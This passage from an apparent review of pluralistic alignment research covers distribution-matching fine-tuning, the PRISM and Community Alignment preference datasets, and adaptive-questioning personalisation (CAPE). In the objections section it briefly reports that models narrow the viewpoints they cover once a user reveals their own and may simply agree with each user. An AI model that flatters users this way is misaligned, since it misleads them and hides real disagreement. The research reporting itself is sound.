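Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model to match the distribution of survey answers to opinion questions. On questions left out of training, the average Wasserstein distance from the survey results was 0.13, compared with 0.22 over the whole dataset before training. Adjusting the original model's temperature to the best single value reduced the distance only to 0.17. Training on one topic also tended to improve the match on others, especially related ones such as politics and trust in institutions.

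But training on multiple-choice opinions lowered the model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge. In a separate experiment, Jo trained the model on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*. Its general knowledge improved, but it cut off about one in three stories early and often told jokes without a punchline. The model had only one billion parameters, which may have made it easier to disrupt than a larger one.

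A model's predictions can also match a group's answers well overall while leaving out a minority view. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group splits 70/20/10 over three answers and a model predicts 70/30/0. Only 10% of the answers would have to change for the two to match, but the model predicts that nobody holds a view that one person in ten holds.

### Recording who prefers what

Most of these methods need data on which people prefer which answers. The PRISM dataset, which is unrelated to the training method of the same name, links people's profiles to their ratings of answers from 21 models in conversations that are often about values. But people can only rate the answers they see. If every answer gives secular advice about grief, the data can't show that some people would have preferred religious comfort.

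Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how serious this limitation is. They showed 15,000 people in five countries several answers to everyday requests, including answers written to express opposing values. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, their answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because people chose from a deliberately varied set of answers while the models wrote their own.

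Only 15% of sets of four answers sampled separately from a model contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values. Asking for four answers representing "diverse values" in a single request raised the figure to 60%. Standard training methods learned traditional preferences poorly from PRISM's original answers but much better from the more varied ones. A single model prompted this way gave better training data than 21 models sampled independently.

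Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can study disagreement about the same text. People also explained 44% of their choices, which can help researchers tell a difference in values from a dislike of, say, long answers.

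### When personalisation asks everyone the same questions

A model could avoid group averages by learning what each user wants, but it has to ask new users. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to ask five questions before answering. In one medical example, eight simulated users with entirely different preferences all got the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention, none of which mattered to any of them. On mathematics problems, the model never changed its next question in response to a user's answer.

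The training reward came only at the end of a conversation, so it gave little information about which questions had helped. The model learned a sequence of questions that worked acceptably on average, which is a form of majority bias in a system designed to personalise.

The proposed alternative, CAPE, first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. After each reply, it updates its estimate of the user's other preferences and asks the question expected to be most informative. For example, someone who rejects a conversational tone is more likely to want formal definitions, so CAPE asks about those next.

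The table shows the average alignment with users' preferences over four kinds of task. A generic answer scores 0% and an answer based on the user's full profile scores 100%.

| Method | Questions asked | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5% |
| Assuming average preferences | 0 | 75.5% |
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning did worse than one that asked no questions and assumed everyone was average. CAPE beat that simple model by only about five points. CAPE also relies on common combinations of preferences, so it may guess wrong about someone with an unusual combination, such as wanting both formality and jokes. Bose and colleagues tested only simulated users, who are more consistent than real people.

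### Objections and replies

One objection is that presenting several views creates false balance on factual questions. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen if the range of reasonable answers is badly defined. Their definition doesn't clearly rule out popular errors, because it includes answers that large parts of the population would agree with. They suggest stating the support or certainty for each answer, although they note that language models struggled to do this.

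Matching a population's views could also mean repeating its prejudices. A developer can exclude harmful views first and then match how common the remaining views are, but someone has to decide which views are harmful. *POW* suggests that existing limits exclude some parts of the political spectrum more than others.

Steering a model by group risks stereotyping, because a label such as "Muslim" or "rural" gives little information about an individual. Using people's recorded answers is safer than relying on what a model associates with the label. Narrower groups soon have too few respondents for reliable estimates, even if they seem fairer. In a survey of 1,000 people, a group of 1% has about ten members, and an estimate that half of them hold some view has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

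Personalisation may also create echo chambers. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed their own. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can look pluralistic across a population while agreeing with each user. One compromise would be to adapt tone and level of detail to the user but still mention serious disagreement. This would not satisfy a user who wants an answer entirely from within their own tradition.

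The hardest objection to answer is about who defines the groups. Rios-Sialer argues that the people affected should name the differences that matter, but they may disagree about those too. How the groups are defined can change the result even when everyone's opinions stay the same. If a developer gives equal weight to coffee drinkers and tea drinkers, tea counts for half. If the developer splits the tea drinkers into green and black and weights all three groups equally, tea counts for two thirds.
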